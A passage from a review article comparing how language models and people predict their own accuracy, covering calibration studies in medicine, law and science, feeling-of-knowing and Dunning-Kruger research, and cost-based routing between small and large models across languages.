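GPT-5.5 improved on every measure, and its overconfidence was 6 points, compared with 23 for the smaller model. It still failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions. The 3.7% in the original study probably isn't comparable with these figures, since even GPT-4.1 nano did far better.

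The model can choose "I don't know" as one of its answers, so none of these results is a pre-answer forecast. Recognising an invented organ is also different from recognising a subspecialty in which the model is weak. No doctor could answer a question about the Glianorex, while a question about a rare kidney disease may be easy for a specialist but hard for the model.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 ordinary medical questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which they counted as the right choice.

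| Model | Right choices, original → changed | Average confidence, original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% → 19% | 81% → 69% |
| GPT-4o | 78% → 38% | 91% → 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% → 37% | 90% → 87% |

Confidence fell far less than accuracy. But the new option, which says there is too little information to determine the answer, isn't clearly right. Only the correct option was removed, and the question itself still contains all its original information, so a model that knows the answer could reasonably reject the new option. MetaMedQA's "None of the above" option avoids this problem.

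### Law and laboratory science

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) ran a similar test in law with a recent model, GPT-6 Luna. The model had to identify a court's holding (its ruling on a legal question) from a list of options. When the correct holding was missing, the model could abstain, but it still picked a holding in 60% of cases, with an average confidence of 91%. Rejecting answers with confidence below 90% removed many of these mistakes, but finding a suitable cut-off requires graded questions.

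*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) counted how often three chatbots gave a wrong legal conclusion with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. This happened in 31.7% of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. These figures depend on both how often a chatbot is wrong and how well it recognises its mistakes, so a more accurate chatbot can have a lower share even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes.

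A model's internal activity may help identify its errors in law. *Peeking Inside LLMs* (2026) describes a detector trained on features of this activity to catch wrong predictions about bail decisions and violations of statutes. Withholding the flagged predictions raised accuracy on the rest. Because the system can also reverse a flagged prediction, it is safest to treat this as evidence about finished answers. Evidence on pre-answer forecasts in law still comes mainly from the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which training improved models' choices between medical questions but not between legal ones.

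For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models and a group of human experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 405 questions covered 33 subfields, and each expert answered questions in their own subfield. With each prediction, models and experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

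Experts and models were both right about 20% of the time overall. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The models did do better on questions the experts had rated more feasible, so their success was predictable, but not from their own ratings. The models gave their ratings along with their predictions, so those ratings are post-answer evidence. The experts made their ratings independently of the models' answers, so these work as a forecast of the models' success.

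Giving the models relevant background facts raised their accuracy by about 3 points on average but left their confidence roughly the same. Their confidence apparently depended little on how much they knew about the experiment.

### The Dunning-Kruger claim about code models

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate themselves the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) argues that language models behave similarly in programming. Six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. According to the paper, they were most overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and better calibrated or underconfident in Python and JavaScript.

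The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, a model gave a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer, which makes it post-answer evidence. For relative confidence, it read two questions and picked the one it was more confident of answering. This is a pre-answer forecast, at least for the models that don't reason first, but it only ranks questions. The researchers turned many such choices into ratings like those of chess players and rescaled them:

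relative confidence = (question's rating − lowest rating) ÷ (highest rating − lowest rating)

They then subtracted accuracy from average confidence to get overconfidence. This works for absolute confidence but not for relative confidence. The formula always gives 0 to the lowest-rated question and 1 to the highest-rated, even if the model would get all of them right or all of them wrong. Two models that rank the questions in the same way will have the same average:

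| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 20% |
| Average relative confidence | 50% | 50% |
| Apparent overconfidence | −40 points | +30 points |

The weak model seems overconfident and the strong one underconfident, although neither has estimated its accuracy. The paper reports this pattern and suggests that stronger models may be underconfident. The same problem can affect comparisons between programming languages. If a model's choices are unrelated to the language, its confidence will average about 50% in every language, and it will look most overconfident in the languages where its accuracy is lowest.

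The paper's main table of correlations defines overestimation as absolute confidence minus relative confidence. That difference doesn't involve accuracy, so its correlation of +0.775 with accuracy is not evidence about overconfidence in either direction. The table seems to contradict the paper's text because, in the usual sense of overestimation, the correlation would mean that models overestimate themselves more in the languages they handle well.

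The table also gives the same correlation (0.775) and p-value (0.00000002) for the comparison across 37 languages and the comparison across six models. That p-value is about right for 37 languages, but for six models it would be about 0.07, so the figures for models are probably a copying error. Another table reports that confidence is correlated with how rare a language is, but this too is a result about confidence rather than overconfidence.

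The result for absolute confidence holds despite these problems. The paper's plots show confidence and accuracy on the same scale, and the gap between them is larger in programming languages where the models do badly. This fits the finding by Du and colleagues that confidence often falls less than accuracy outside English. However, the questions differ between programming languages, so those about COBOL may have been harder. A model that always stated 90% confidence would also produce this pattern without any human-like bias. Psychologists similarly debate whether the effect in people is partly statistical.

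A model's choices between questions could still provide a useful forecast. Researchers could pair a Python question with a COBOL question, ask the model which it is more likely to get right, and count how often it picks the one it later answers correctly. This would test whether the model expects to do worse in COBOL, without converting its choices into percentages.

### Why a field's name can be a poor guide

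A model might lower its forecast whenever a question comes from an uncommon specialty. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from six common and five less common clinical specialties. The table shows the accuracy of two of these models in five of the specialties.

| Specialty | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology (common) | 78% | 53% |
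| Infectious diseases (common) | 75% | 40% |
| Biomedical engineering (less common) | 87% | 79% |
| Clinical psychology (less common) | 93% | 76% |
| Speech-language pathology (less common) | 34% | 29% |

For these two models, lower forecasts would have been right in speech-language pathology but wrong in the other four less common specialties. The likely reason is that questions for the less common specialties came from free mock tests and practice exams, which may have been easier than the collections of medical exam questions used for the common specialties. In speech-language pathology, all ten models scored between 27% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. Such uniformly low scores could mean that something is wrong with the questions.

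Accuracy also depends on what a question asks for. Llama 3.1 70B got 85% of questions about definitions right, but only 69% about procedures and operations. Testoni and Calixto also measured post-answer confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how well the answers agreed. This measure separated right from wrong answers less well on the harder types of question. A single forecast for cardiology would therefore be too low for some types of question and too high for others.

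Broader groups of subjects hide even more variation. In Cacioli's atlas, a model with informative confidence in one subject was no more likely to have it in another subject from the same group than in one from a different group (the correlation was 0.17 in both cases). Informative confidence in accounting is therefore little reason to trust a model's confidence in law, although both are in the applied group.

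A single forecast for a group of specialties can match the group's average accuracy exactly but be badly wrong for some of the people who rely on it. Llama 3.1 70B averages 79% accuracy across the eleven specialties. A forecast of 79% for "medicine" would be 14 points too low for a clinical psychologist and 45 points too high for a speech therapist.

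## How well people know the limits of their own expertise

People also have to judge whether they can answer a question before they have an answer. A heart specialist asked about a skin disease may decide at once to look it up or ask a colleague. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the 1960s. Their experiments suggest people rely on signs that usually accompany knowledge, such as familiar words. These signs can mislead people in an unfamiliar field and sometimes in their own.

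### The feeling of knowing

The feeling of knowing is a person's judgment that they know something they have not yet recalled. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested how accurate it is. His procedure has three steps:

1. People answer general-information questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system.
2. For each question they fail, they predict whether they would recognise the right answer.
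3. They take a multiple-choice test on those questions, with options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter.

In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that the predictions were fairly accurate. He suggested that a monitor in memory detects whether an item is stored, which would save people from searching for something that isn't there.

These predictions are only partly forecasts made before answering, because people make them before the multiple-choice test but after trying and failing to recall the answer.

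Dozens of later experiments used versions of this procedure. According to Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, they usually found accuracy above chance but far from perfect. In an experiment of their own, 32 students answered questions until they had missed 21. The students then ranked the missed questions by how likely they were to recognise the answers, and took a four-option test on nine of them. Nelson and colleagues scored the rankings with gamma, a measure that many of these studies use:

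gamma = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ (pairs in either order)

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. If there are no ties in the forecasts, AUROC equals (gamma + 1) ÷ 2. The students' average gamma was 0.29 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.43), equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.64.

Part of the shortfall comes from the test's multiple-choice format. A student who knows nothing about a question still has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and may do better by ruling out implausible options. Correct guesses of either kind make the predictions look worse than they were.

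### Familiar problems with unknown answers

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) studied judgments people make before trying to recall anything. They trained people on arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27 until some of the answers became familiar. Each time a problem appeared, the person had to choose quickly between recalling the answer and calculating it.

In *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997), people had 850 milliseconds to choose between recalling an answer and calculating it, a limit meant to be too short for them to find the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to start giving a recalled answer or 20 seconds to start giving a calculated one. Their choice was therefore a yes-or-no forecast, made before answering, of whether they could recall the answer.

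People usually chose well between recalling an answer and calculating it, but Reder and Ritter misled them by switching the operator in problems they had practised, for instance from multiplication to addition. People had not learned the answers to these new problems, yet they were as likely to choose recall as they were for the originals. How often people had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choice better than whether they knew the answer.

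Another possible explanation was that people might have mistaken the altered problem for the original, begun to recall the original's answer, and based their choice on that. Schunn and colleagues tested this by showing some problems repeatedly but usually clearing the screen as soon as the person had chosen. People answered these problems only two of every seven times they appeared, so they had little chance to learn the answers.

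Schunn and colleagues analysed data from 20 people, who could quickly give the right answer to 26% of the ordinary problems but only 10% of the rarely answered ones. Even so, after accounting for how long people had spent on each problem, the researchers found no difference in how often people chose recall. Seeing a problem repeatedly made people think they could recall an answer they had hardly had a chance to learn.

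The researchers also built a computer model of the choice. In this model, each problem has a strength that grows with every presentation and fades with time:

strength = 5 × Σ (trials since each presentation)^(−0.175)

A problem that appeared 1, 10 and 100 trials ago has a strength of 5 × (1 + 0.67 + 0.45) = 10.6. When the problem appears again, its numbers and operator add activation, and a higher total makes the model more likely to choose recall. The calculation does not include whether the person knows the answer.

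Familiarity was nevertheless a good guide in most of the experiment. The average gamma was 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for an invented operation. People had usually learned the answers to the problems they had seen most often, so familiarity and knowledge went together except on the rarely answered problems.

Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, separated the feeling of knowing from actual recall. People learned pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word when they saw the first. Producing the second word during learning, instead of reading it, improved recall but didn't change the feeling of knowing. Rating the pleasantness of the first word beforehand raised the feeling of knowing without improving recall. The separation was less clear in a third experiment with general-information questions, where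 exposure to either the question's words or the answer raised the feeling of knowing.

A specialist question can produce the same error. Someone who has often read the word "estoppel" may feel able to answer a question about it without knowing the legal rule. Similarly, a probe may forecast a high chance of a correct answer when a question contains a familiar name.

### What comes to mind, right or wrong

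Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because people often begin to search their memory before judging whether they know something. Koriat (1993) argued in *How Do We Know That We Know?* that the feeling of knowing comes from this search. The more that comes to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling, but people can't directly check whether what came to mind is correct. He rejected the idea that people have a monitor like the one Hart proposed, which he compared to a computer's directory that shows whether a file exists without opening it.

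Koriat tested this on 30 students with strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. Each of 40 trials went as follows:

1. The string appeared for one second.
2. The student named the colours of words on a screen for 18 seconds, to prevent rehearsal.
3. The student reported as many letters as they could remember. Each correct letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter cancelled all the points for that trial, which discouraged guessing.
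4. The student stated the chance, from 0 to 100, of picking out the full string from eight options.
5. The student took that test.

The judgment falls between a forecast and post-answer confidence, since it comes after an attempt at recall but before the final test.

| Letters reported | Average stated chance | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
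| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

Only 10 of the students had any trials in the top row. The stated chance rose with the number of letters, as Koriat predicted, and so did recognition, apart from one small dip. But when Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters, students were more confident on those with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons. Their recognition was worse on those trials in 15 of 19 comparisons. On two trials, a student reported four wrong letters, which were the string from the previous trial. The stated chance on those two trials averaged 90%.

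The feeling still predicted recognition well overall, because 89% of the letters that students reported were correct. The chances students gave of recognizing a string closely matched how often they did, without the overconfidence that psychologists usually find in such studies. The average gamma for individual students was 0.55, higher than the 0.29 that Nelson and colleagues found, but Koriat included strings that the student had recalled in full, which are easier to judge.

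Students did have some indirect information about accuracy. When they reported four letters, they gave an average chance of 89% if all four were right and 82% if some were wrong. A second experiment, with 24 students and five-letter strings, suggested that this information came from the speed of recall. Correct letters came to mind faster than wrong ones, and students were more confident when recall was fast (43% against 39%, with the number of letters held constant).

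Koriat's account gives a reason to expect people to overestimate how well they will do in an unfamiliar field. Suppose a person predicts success whenever any answer comes to mind. In a familiar field, an answer comes to mind for 80 of 100 questions, and 72 of those answers are right. In an unfamiliar field, an answer comes to mind for 70 of 100 questions, but only 35 are right. The forecast falls from 80% to 70% while accuracy falls from 72% to 35%, so the person predicts only 10 points of the 37-point drop. The forecast would have been much more accurate if the unfamiliar questions had brought no answers to mind.

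Two of Koriat's earlier studies, from 1975 and 1976, involved unfamiliar languages. People saw a pair of opposites in English and tried to match them with the corresponding pair in an unrelated language. In the first study, people did better than chance and were more accurate when they were more confident. For the second, Koriat added many items on which most people choose the wrong match. Confidence and accuracy were positively correlated on the items most people got right and negatively correlated on those most got wrong. People's confidence seems to have reflected how appealing a match was, whether or not it was correct. They rated matches they had already made, so the ratings are evidence about confidence after answering.

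Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, combined the two explanations. In their model, familiarity affects the judgment first. If the question seems familiar enough, the person searches memory, and what comes to mind also affects the judgment. Unfamiliar wording would therefore lower a forecast quickly. If the wording were familiar, a wrong answer that came to mind easily could raise the forecast.

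### Physics and music students

Experts recognize more of the terms in their field and can recall more about it, so both cues should raise their forecasts there. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein (1987) tested whether those forecasts are also more accurate. They recruited students who had taken varying numbers of courses in physics or music theory. Each student read 16 texts from the two fields and rated their confidence that they could judge whether inferences from each text's main principles were correct. The students were then tested on those inferences, so their ratings are forecasts made before answering.

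Glenberg and Epstein used "calibration" for the association between confidence and performance, which is closer to discrimination. They found that:

- Across the two fields, confidence tracked performance well. Students were more confident in the field where they did better.
- Within a field, students with more training were worse at telling which texts they had understood.

Glenberg and Epstein suggest that students classified themselves as expert or non-expert in a field and based their confidence on that, instead of assessing each text. A physics student who does this will correctly expect to do better in physics than in music, but will give similar confidence ratings to physics texts they understood and ones they didn't.

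Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987) reached a similar explanation from three experiments in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*. Readers seemed to judge their familiarity with the general subject instead of what they had learned from the text. Their judgments improved when they first took a practice test, which gave them evidence of what they had understood.

The claim that training makes the judgments worse is less secure. With 16 texts split between two fields, each student's score within a field depends on only a few texts. Later research has also not consistently found that the quality of such judgments depends on the field, and Schraw (1997) and Winne and Muis (2003), for example, found no evidence that it does. The finding that students could predict which field they would do better in is more useful here, because it shows that people can predict that they will do worse in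 a field without being able to pick out the questions they will get wrong.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect and the regression objection

People with little training may not know what they are missing. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, logic and grammar, and asked them to estimate how their ability and scores compared with other students'. The lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile on average, meaning they outscored 12% of the group, but they placed themselves at the 62nd. The highest-scoring quarter underestimated their standing.

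Kruger and Dunning argued that poor performers have trouble recognising their mistakes because people need the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to recognise one. They later gave some students a short lesson in logic, and the poor performers who had the lesson became better at recognising how badly they had done on an earlier test. Students made most of these estimates after a test, so the results are mainly evidence about how confident groups of people are after answering.

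Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (2002) that two simpler processes could produce the same pattern. One is that people tend to rate themselves above average. The other is regression to the mean. Extreme scores are partly luck, so a person in the bottom quarter has probably had some bad luck on the test, and an accurate estimate of their ability will usually be higher than their score.

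A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose everyone places themselves at the 62nd percentile, whatever their ability:

| Quarter by test score | Average percentile | Estimate | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 62 | +49.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62 | +24.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 62 | −0.5 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 62 | −25.5 |

The lowest-scoring quarter of people seem to overestimate themselves the most, although they have no less insight into their own ability than anyone else. Their average percentile is close to 12 by definition, so the test scores in Dunning and Kruger's well-known comparison of estimated and actual percentiles are unsurprising.

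The debate has continued since then. Several studies support the original explanation:

- Joyce Ehrlinger and colleagues, in *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (2008), corrected for the unreliability of the tests. Poor performers still overestimated themselves considerably, even when accurate estimates earned money.
- Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths, in *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect Supports Insensitivity to Evidence in Low Performers* (2021), compared mathematical models of the effect in two large experiments. The results fitted best if low performers were worse at telling which of their own answers were right.

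Others support a mainly statistical one:

- Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman, in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (2006), used 12 tasks of varying difficulty. On moderately hard tasks, the best and worst performers were about equally accurate about their rank, and on the hardest tasks the best performers were less accurate.
- Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski, in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact* (2020), compared 929 people's ratings of their own intelligence with their test scores. They used methods that avoid sorting people into quarters, and found little sign that less intelligent people judged themselves less accurately.

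The results conflict less than they seem to, because judging one's rank is different from judging one's score. On a hard test, a strong performer may know exactly how many answers they got right but underestimate their rank because they wrongly assume that others did equally well. Predicting one's own accuracy doesn't require knowing how other people did.

Evidence on individual answers gives some support to Kruger and Dunning's mechanism. In Koriat's first experiment, the 16 students with the best recognition scores had an average gamma of 0.67, compared with 0.40 for the other 14. Koriat attributes the difference to what came to mind, since students with better memories had more correct letters and fewer wrong ones on which to base a judgment. If the same applies within a person, someone working in their weaker field would be less accurate and less able to tell which answers were wrong.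 But Koriat's students differed in their memory for letters, not in expertise, and the Dunning-Kruger experiments compare different people, so neither set of results tests one person in two fields.

### Invented terms and physicians' self-assessments

Confidence in their own expertise can also lead people to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about a list of financial terms. Most of the terms were real, but some, such as "annualized credit" and "pre-rated stocks", were invented. The more people thought they knew about personal finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for their actual financial knowledge.

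The effect was specific to a field. People who thought they knew a lot about biology, for example, mainly overclaimed about biology. Warning people that some terms were made up didn't weaken the link, which suggests that they were not simply trying to impress. In the last experiment, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz to make them feel more expert. Those people then claimed more familiarity with places that don't exist.

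The participants were members of the public who rated their own expertise, so the results don't show that qualified economists or biologists would do the same. They rated their knowledge of the terms without answering questions about them. These ratings resemble forecasts, but there is no correct answer to compare them with. The medical questions about the fictional Glianorex test models in a similar way, but the models must also answer them.

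*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (David Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam or an observer's rating. In 13 of the 20 comparisons in these studies, self-ratings had little or no relationship with the outside measure, or an inverse one. The other seven showed a positive relationship. Some of the least accurate self-ratings came from the least skilled doctors and from the most confident.

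Most of these comparisons concern how doctors differ from one another, and doctors assessed themselves before the outside measure in some studies and after it in others. A doctor who misjudges how they compare with colleagues might still know that they are better at cardiology than at dermatology. The review is therefore strong evidence against using general self-ratings to find weak doctors, but weaker evidence about whether a doctor can predict that they will do worse in one specialty than another.

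### People and models on the same kinds of question

Two studies compare people's judgments with those of language models. Cash and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same trivia questions and hand-drawn sketches, and collected estimates of their scores before and after each task. The models' confidence was at least as accurate as people's, but people tended to adjust their estimates based on how the task had gone, and the models often failed to. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, estimated beforehand that it would get 10 sketches right, got about one right, and then raised its estimate to more than 14.

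This suggests that people gained something from attempting the task that Gemini did not. A person who can't think what a sketch shows will probably remember the difficulty, whereas Gemini had produced 20 guesses without ever failing to come up with one. However, the models in this experiment are now old, and in Kale's later comparison on academic problems, models usually estimated their accuracy better after answering than before.

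People typically underestimate themselves on easy tasks and overestimate themselves on hard ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Xu and colleagues compared three models from 2024 with published findings about people. According to Barkan and colleagues' summary of the comparison, difficulty affected the models' calibration less than people's. Xu and colleagues did not ask a new group of people the same questions, so differences in the questions may explain part of this result.

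Less sensitivity in this sense isn't necessarily a weakness. In the hard-easy effect, people's forecasts fall by less than their accuracy when questions get harder. If a person's accuracy falls from 80% on easy questions to 40% on hard ones, and their forecast falls from 75% to 55%, they have predicted half of the drop. A model with the same accuracy that is overconfident by 15 points on both sets of questions would forecast 95% and 55%, and so predict the whole drop.

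Later evidence, such as the command-line experiment by Suvarna and colleagues, is consistent with models being able to recognise harder tasks, but the forecasts in that experiment barely reflected differences in ability between models. The research on people has no close equivalent of that comparison, because it would require comparing independent forecasts by two people of different ability on the same questions.

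Xu and colleagues also told the models to answer as different kinds of people, such as an expert or a layperson. The models' stated confidence changed to match the stereotype of each kind of person, but their accuracy stayed the same. This resembles the geography quiz, in which feeling more expert led people to claim more knowledge. The mechanism may be different, because a model told to play an expert may just be imitating how experts write.

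### Comparing the cues and the feedback

People and models use some similar cues. The evidence for people comes from experiments that changed a cue and measured the effect, while much of the evidence for models is correlational.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Raises the feeling of knowing even when the answer is unknown | Some internal features respond to known names and influence whether a model answers |
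| Competing answers | More information, right or wrong, raises confidence | Trained forecasts often follow how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong |
| Apparent difficulty | Forecasts usually fall by less than accuracy | Forecasts can fall by most of the drop on visibly harder tasks |
| Knowledge of one's own strengths | Memory of courses, work and past results | Training, or a record in the prompt |
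| Result of an attempt | Often changes later estimates | Changes them in some models and not others |

The second row is the closest match. In Koriat's experiment, wrong letters made students more confident, and in the medical tests by Yax and colleagues, forecasts stayed high when a model consistently favoured a wrong option. In both cases, the forecast works as long as whatever comes most readily is usually correct. That is least likely to hold in an unfamiliar language or specialty.

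People and models receive feedback in different ways. The people in Schunn and colleagues' experiment saw the correct answer and their score after each problem they answered, and their choices were accurate. A doctor may wait months to learn that a diagnosis was wrong or, if the patient goes elsewhere, never find out. A deployed model usually learns nothing from its mistakes once a conversation ends. Within a conversation it can use its earlier results, as in Barkan and colleagues' paid contracts, where some models began to decline more offers. However, several smaller models became worse at separating solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

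However, developers can give a model far more feedback than any person receives by grading thousands of its answers and training it on the results. They can also run the same question many times from the same starting point, which gives a success rate to compare with the model's forecast. Researchers can't measure a person's success rate on a single question this way, because the person remembers earlier attempts.

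How readily information comes to mind is a useful cue for people partly because they often recall nothing. An English speaker who knows no Yoruba can't read a question in it, and so can easily predict failure. A language model, by contrast, can continue almost any text and may write a fluent answer to a question it has misread. The model may have some internal equivalent of a blank, for instance when it spreads its probability thinly over many possible answers, but the percentage it states may not reflect it.

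A physics student also remembers studying physics. A model has no comparable memory of how much Yoruba, Scottish English or nephrology its training data contained, although that data may have included descriptions of how earlier models performed in them. A model therefore has less information for the kind of self-classification that helped students forecast the difference between physics and music, unless developers supply a record of what its training data contained.

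None of these experiments asked people the same questions in a first and a second language, or in a dialect and the standard form. The closest human equivalent to testing a model in Yoruba would be to ask a bilingual doctor to predict their accuracy on the same medical questions in both languages before answering any.

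## Sending questions to a stronger model

One use for a forecast is routing, or choosing which model should handle a question. A small model is cheap and often good enough, so a company may want to pay for a larger one only where it would help. Questions in a language or field where the small model is weak are obvious candidates for the larger one, provided the small model predicts that it will do worse on them.

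Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, distinguish routing from cascading. In routing, software picks one model before any model has answered, so it relies on pre-answer forecasts. In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the software then decides whether to ask a larger one. A cascade can use post-answer confidence, which is often more accurate, but it has to run the small model even when it discards the answer. Dekoninck and colleagues worked out the best strategy for each design and concluded that how well these strategies work depends mainly on how accurate the estimates are.

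### When a larger model is worth its cost

Suppose the small model has a chance p_S of answering correctly and the large model a chance p_L. They cost c_S and c_L per question, and a correct answer is worth V. The expected values of the two choices are:

keep the question = p_S × V − c_S

send it on = p_L × V − c_L

Sending it on is better when

(p_L − p_S) × V > c_L − c_S

Sending a question to the large model is worthwhile only if the expected gain in accuracy, multiplied by the value of a correct answer, exceeds the added cost. In a cascade, the small model has already run before this decision, so the added cost is the full cost of running the large model, c_L.

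Rearranging gives a cut-off for the small model's forecast:

send the question on if p_S < p_L − (added cost ÷ V)

If a correct answer is worth $1 and the large model is right 85% of the time and costs 15 cents more, the cut-off is 0.70.

In *Pyramid MoA*, Khaled (2026) writes the same rule in terms of failure. Asking the large model is worthwhile only when the small model's chance of failing exceeds the large model's chance of failing plus the added cost divided by V. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the large model got 58% right, so even if it had been free, asking it would have been worthwhile only when the small model was more than 42% likely to fail.

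*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also includes the cost of the remaining steps when an agent is partway through a long task, which makes handing over to a stronger model more attractive early in the task.

### Why the small model's chance of failure is not enough

It is tempting to send on every question that the small model will probably get wrong. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, show how wasteful this can be. They gave 250 school mathematics problems to two versions of Gemma 3, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Their results imply this breakdown:

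| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

Sending a problem to the large model helps only when the small model would get it wrong and the large model would get it right (the bottom-left cell). If we could perfectly predict the small model's failures, we would send 62.8% of the problems to the large model, and it would also fail on about two thirds of those.

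Pishehvar and colleagues drew ten answers per problem from the small model and used the disagreement among them as a measure of its confidence after answering. Disagreement predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871, and whether the large model would correct them with an AUROC of 0.734. The number of steps in the solution, a rough measure of difficulty, had an AUROC of 0.649 for the first prediction and 0.522, close to guessing, for the second. The benefit of a larger model tends to peak at medium difficulty, because both models solve the easy problems and fail on the hard ones.

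Sending 56% of the problems to the large model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone, because the small model correctly answered some problems that the large one would have got wrong. But drawing ten answers before each decision made this about 39% more expensive than always using the large model, if cost is proportional to model size. With five answers, some settings were cheaper than the large model and at least as accurate.

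A model that forecasts from the question alone doesn't have to sample answers first. Chen and colleagues used one such forecast, Internal Confidence, to decide which trivia questions to pass to a larger model. The rule still requires an estimate of the larger model's accuracy. A record of past results, like the report cards in *RPRA*, could supply that estimate for the fields it covers.

### A cut-off that fails in Bangla

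Suppose a company uses the cut-off of 0.70 worked out above for all its users. For simplicity, every question in a language gets the same forecast:

| | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's forecast | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Small model's accuracy | 80% | 45% |
| Large model's accuracy | 85% | 75% |
| Choice at a cut-off of 0.70 | Small model | Small model |
| Extra right answers if the company sends on 1,000 questions | 50 | 300 |
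| Value of those answers minus the added cost of $150 | −$100 | +$150 |

Both forecasts are above 0.70, so the small model answers everything. This is the right choice in English. In Bangla, the small model gets 550 of every 1,000 answers wrong, while the large model would get 250 wrong. Using the small model saves the company $150 in each language, but it gives Bangla speakers 300 more wrong answers.

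The company has to correct the forecast itself, which is 30 points too high. A separate cut-off for Bangla wouldn't solve the problem. Because the large model is also weaker in Bangla, the correct cut-off drops to 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60, which leaves the forecast of 0.75 even further above it. Grading 100 of the small model's Bangla answers would measure its accuracy to within about 10 points, enough to reveal an error of this size.

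The outcome would be different if the company sent on a fixed share of questions, starting with the lowest forecasts, because a forecast that falls too little can still rank languages correctly. Bangla questions would go first, since their forecast of 0.75 is lower than 0.82.

### Three model pairs in four languages

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this kind of ranking in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They paired a small and a larger model from each of three families: Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). All the questions were multiple choice. The software pooled the four languages and sent on the half of the questions with the smallest margin:

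margin = probability of the top option − probability of the second option

This is close to a pre-answer signal because the small model writes nothing. It still counts as post-answer confidence because the top option is the model's answer, and the design is a cascade.

The table gives the range over the three pairs. The AUROC, averaged over the pairs, measures how well a small margin predicts that the larger model will correct a mistake. The gain is the improvement in accuracy over sending a random half of the questions to the larger model.

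| Task | AUROC | Gain over random | Gap between most and least escalated language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.61 | 1.4 to 4.7 points | 8.7 to 30.3 points |
| Topic classification | 0.71 | 2.5 to 5.6 points | 3.4 to 25.5 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.51 | −1.0 to 1.1 points | 4.6 to 11.3 points |

The margin was almost useless on knowledge questions. Even on the 20% of these questions with the largest margins, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. The larger models corrected the small models' answers on 15% to 18% of all knowledge questions, but these questions were not concentrated where the margin was small.

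Sending on a larger share of questions in one language than in another is not necessarily unfair. The largest gap was 30.33 points, with Qwen3 sending on 28% of the English reading questions and 59% of the Hindi ones. The larger Qwen3 model improved accuracy by 16 points in English and 27 in Hindi, so there was more to gain from sending on Hindi questions.

Llama 3.2 made a different error on the same task. It sent on 68% of Bangla questions and 42% of English ones, although the larger model would have added only 23 points in Bangla, compared with 36 in English. The margin identified Bangla as the small model's weakest language, but the larger model would have helped more in English.

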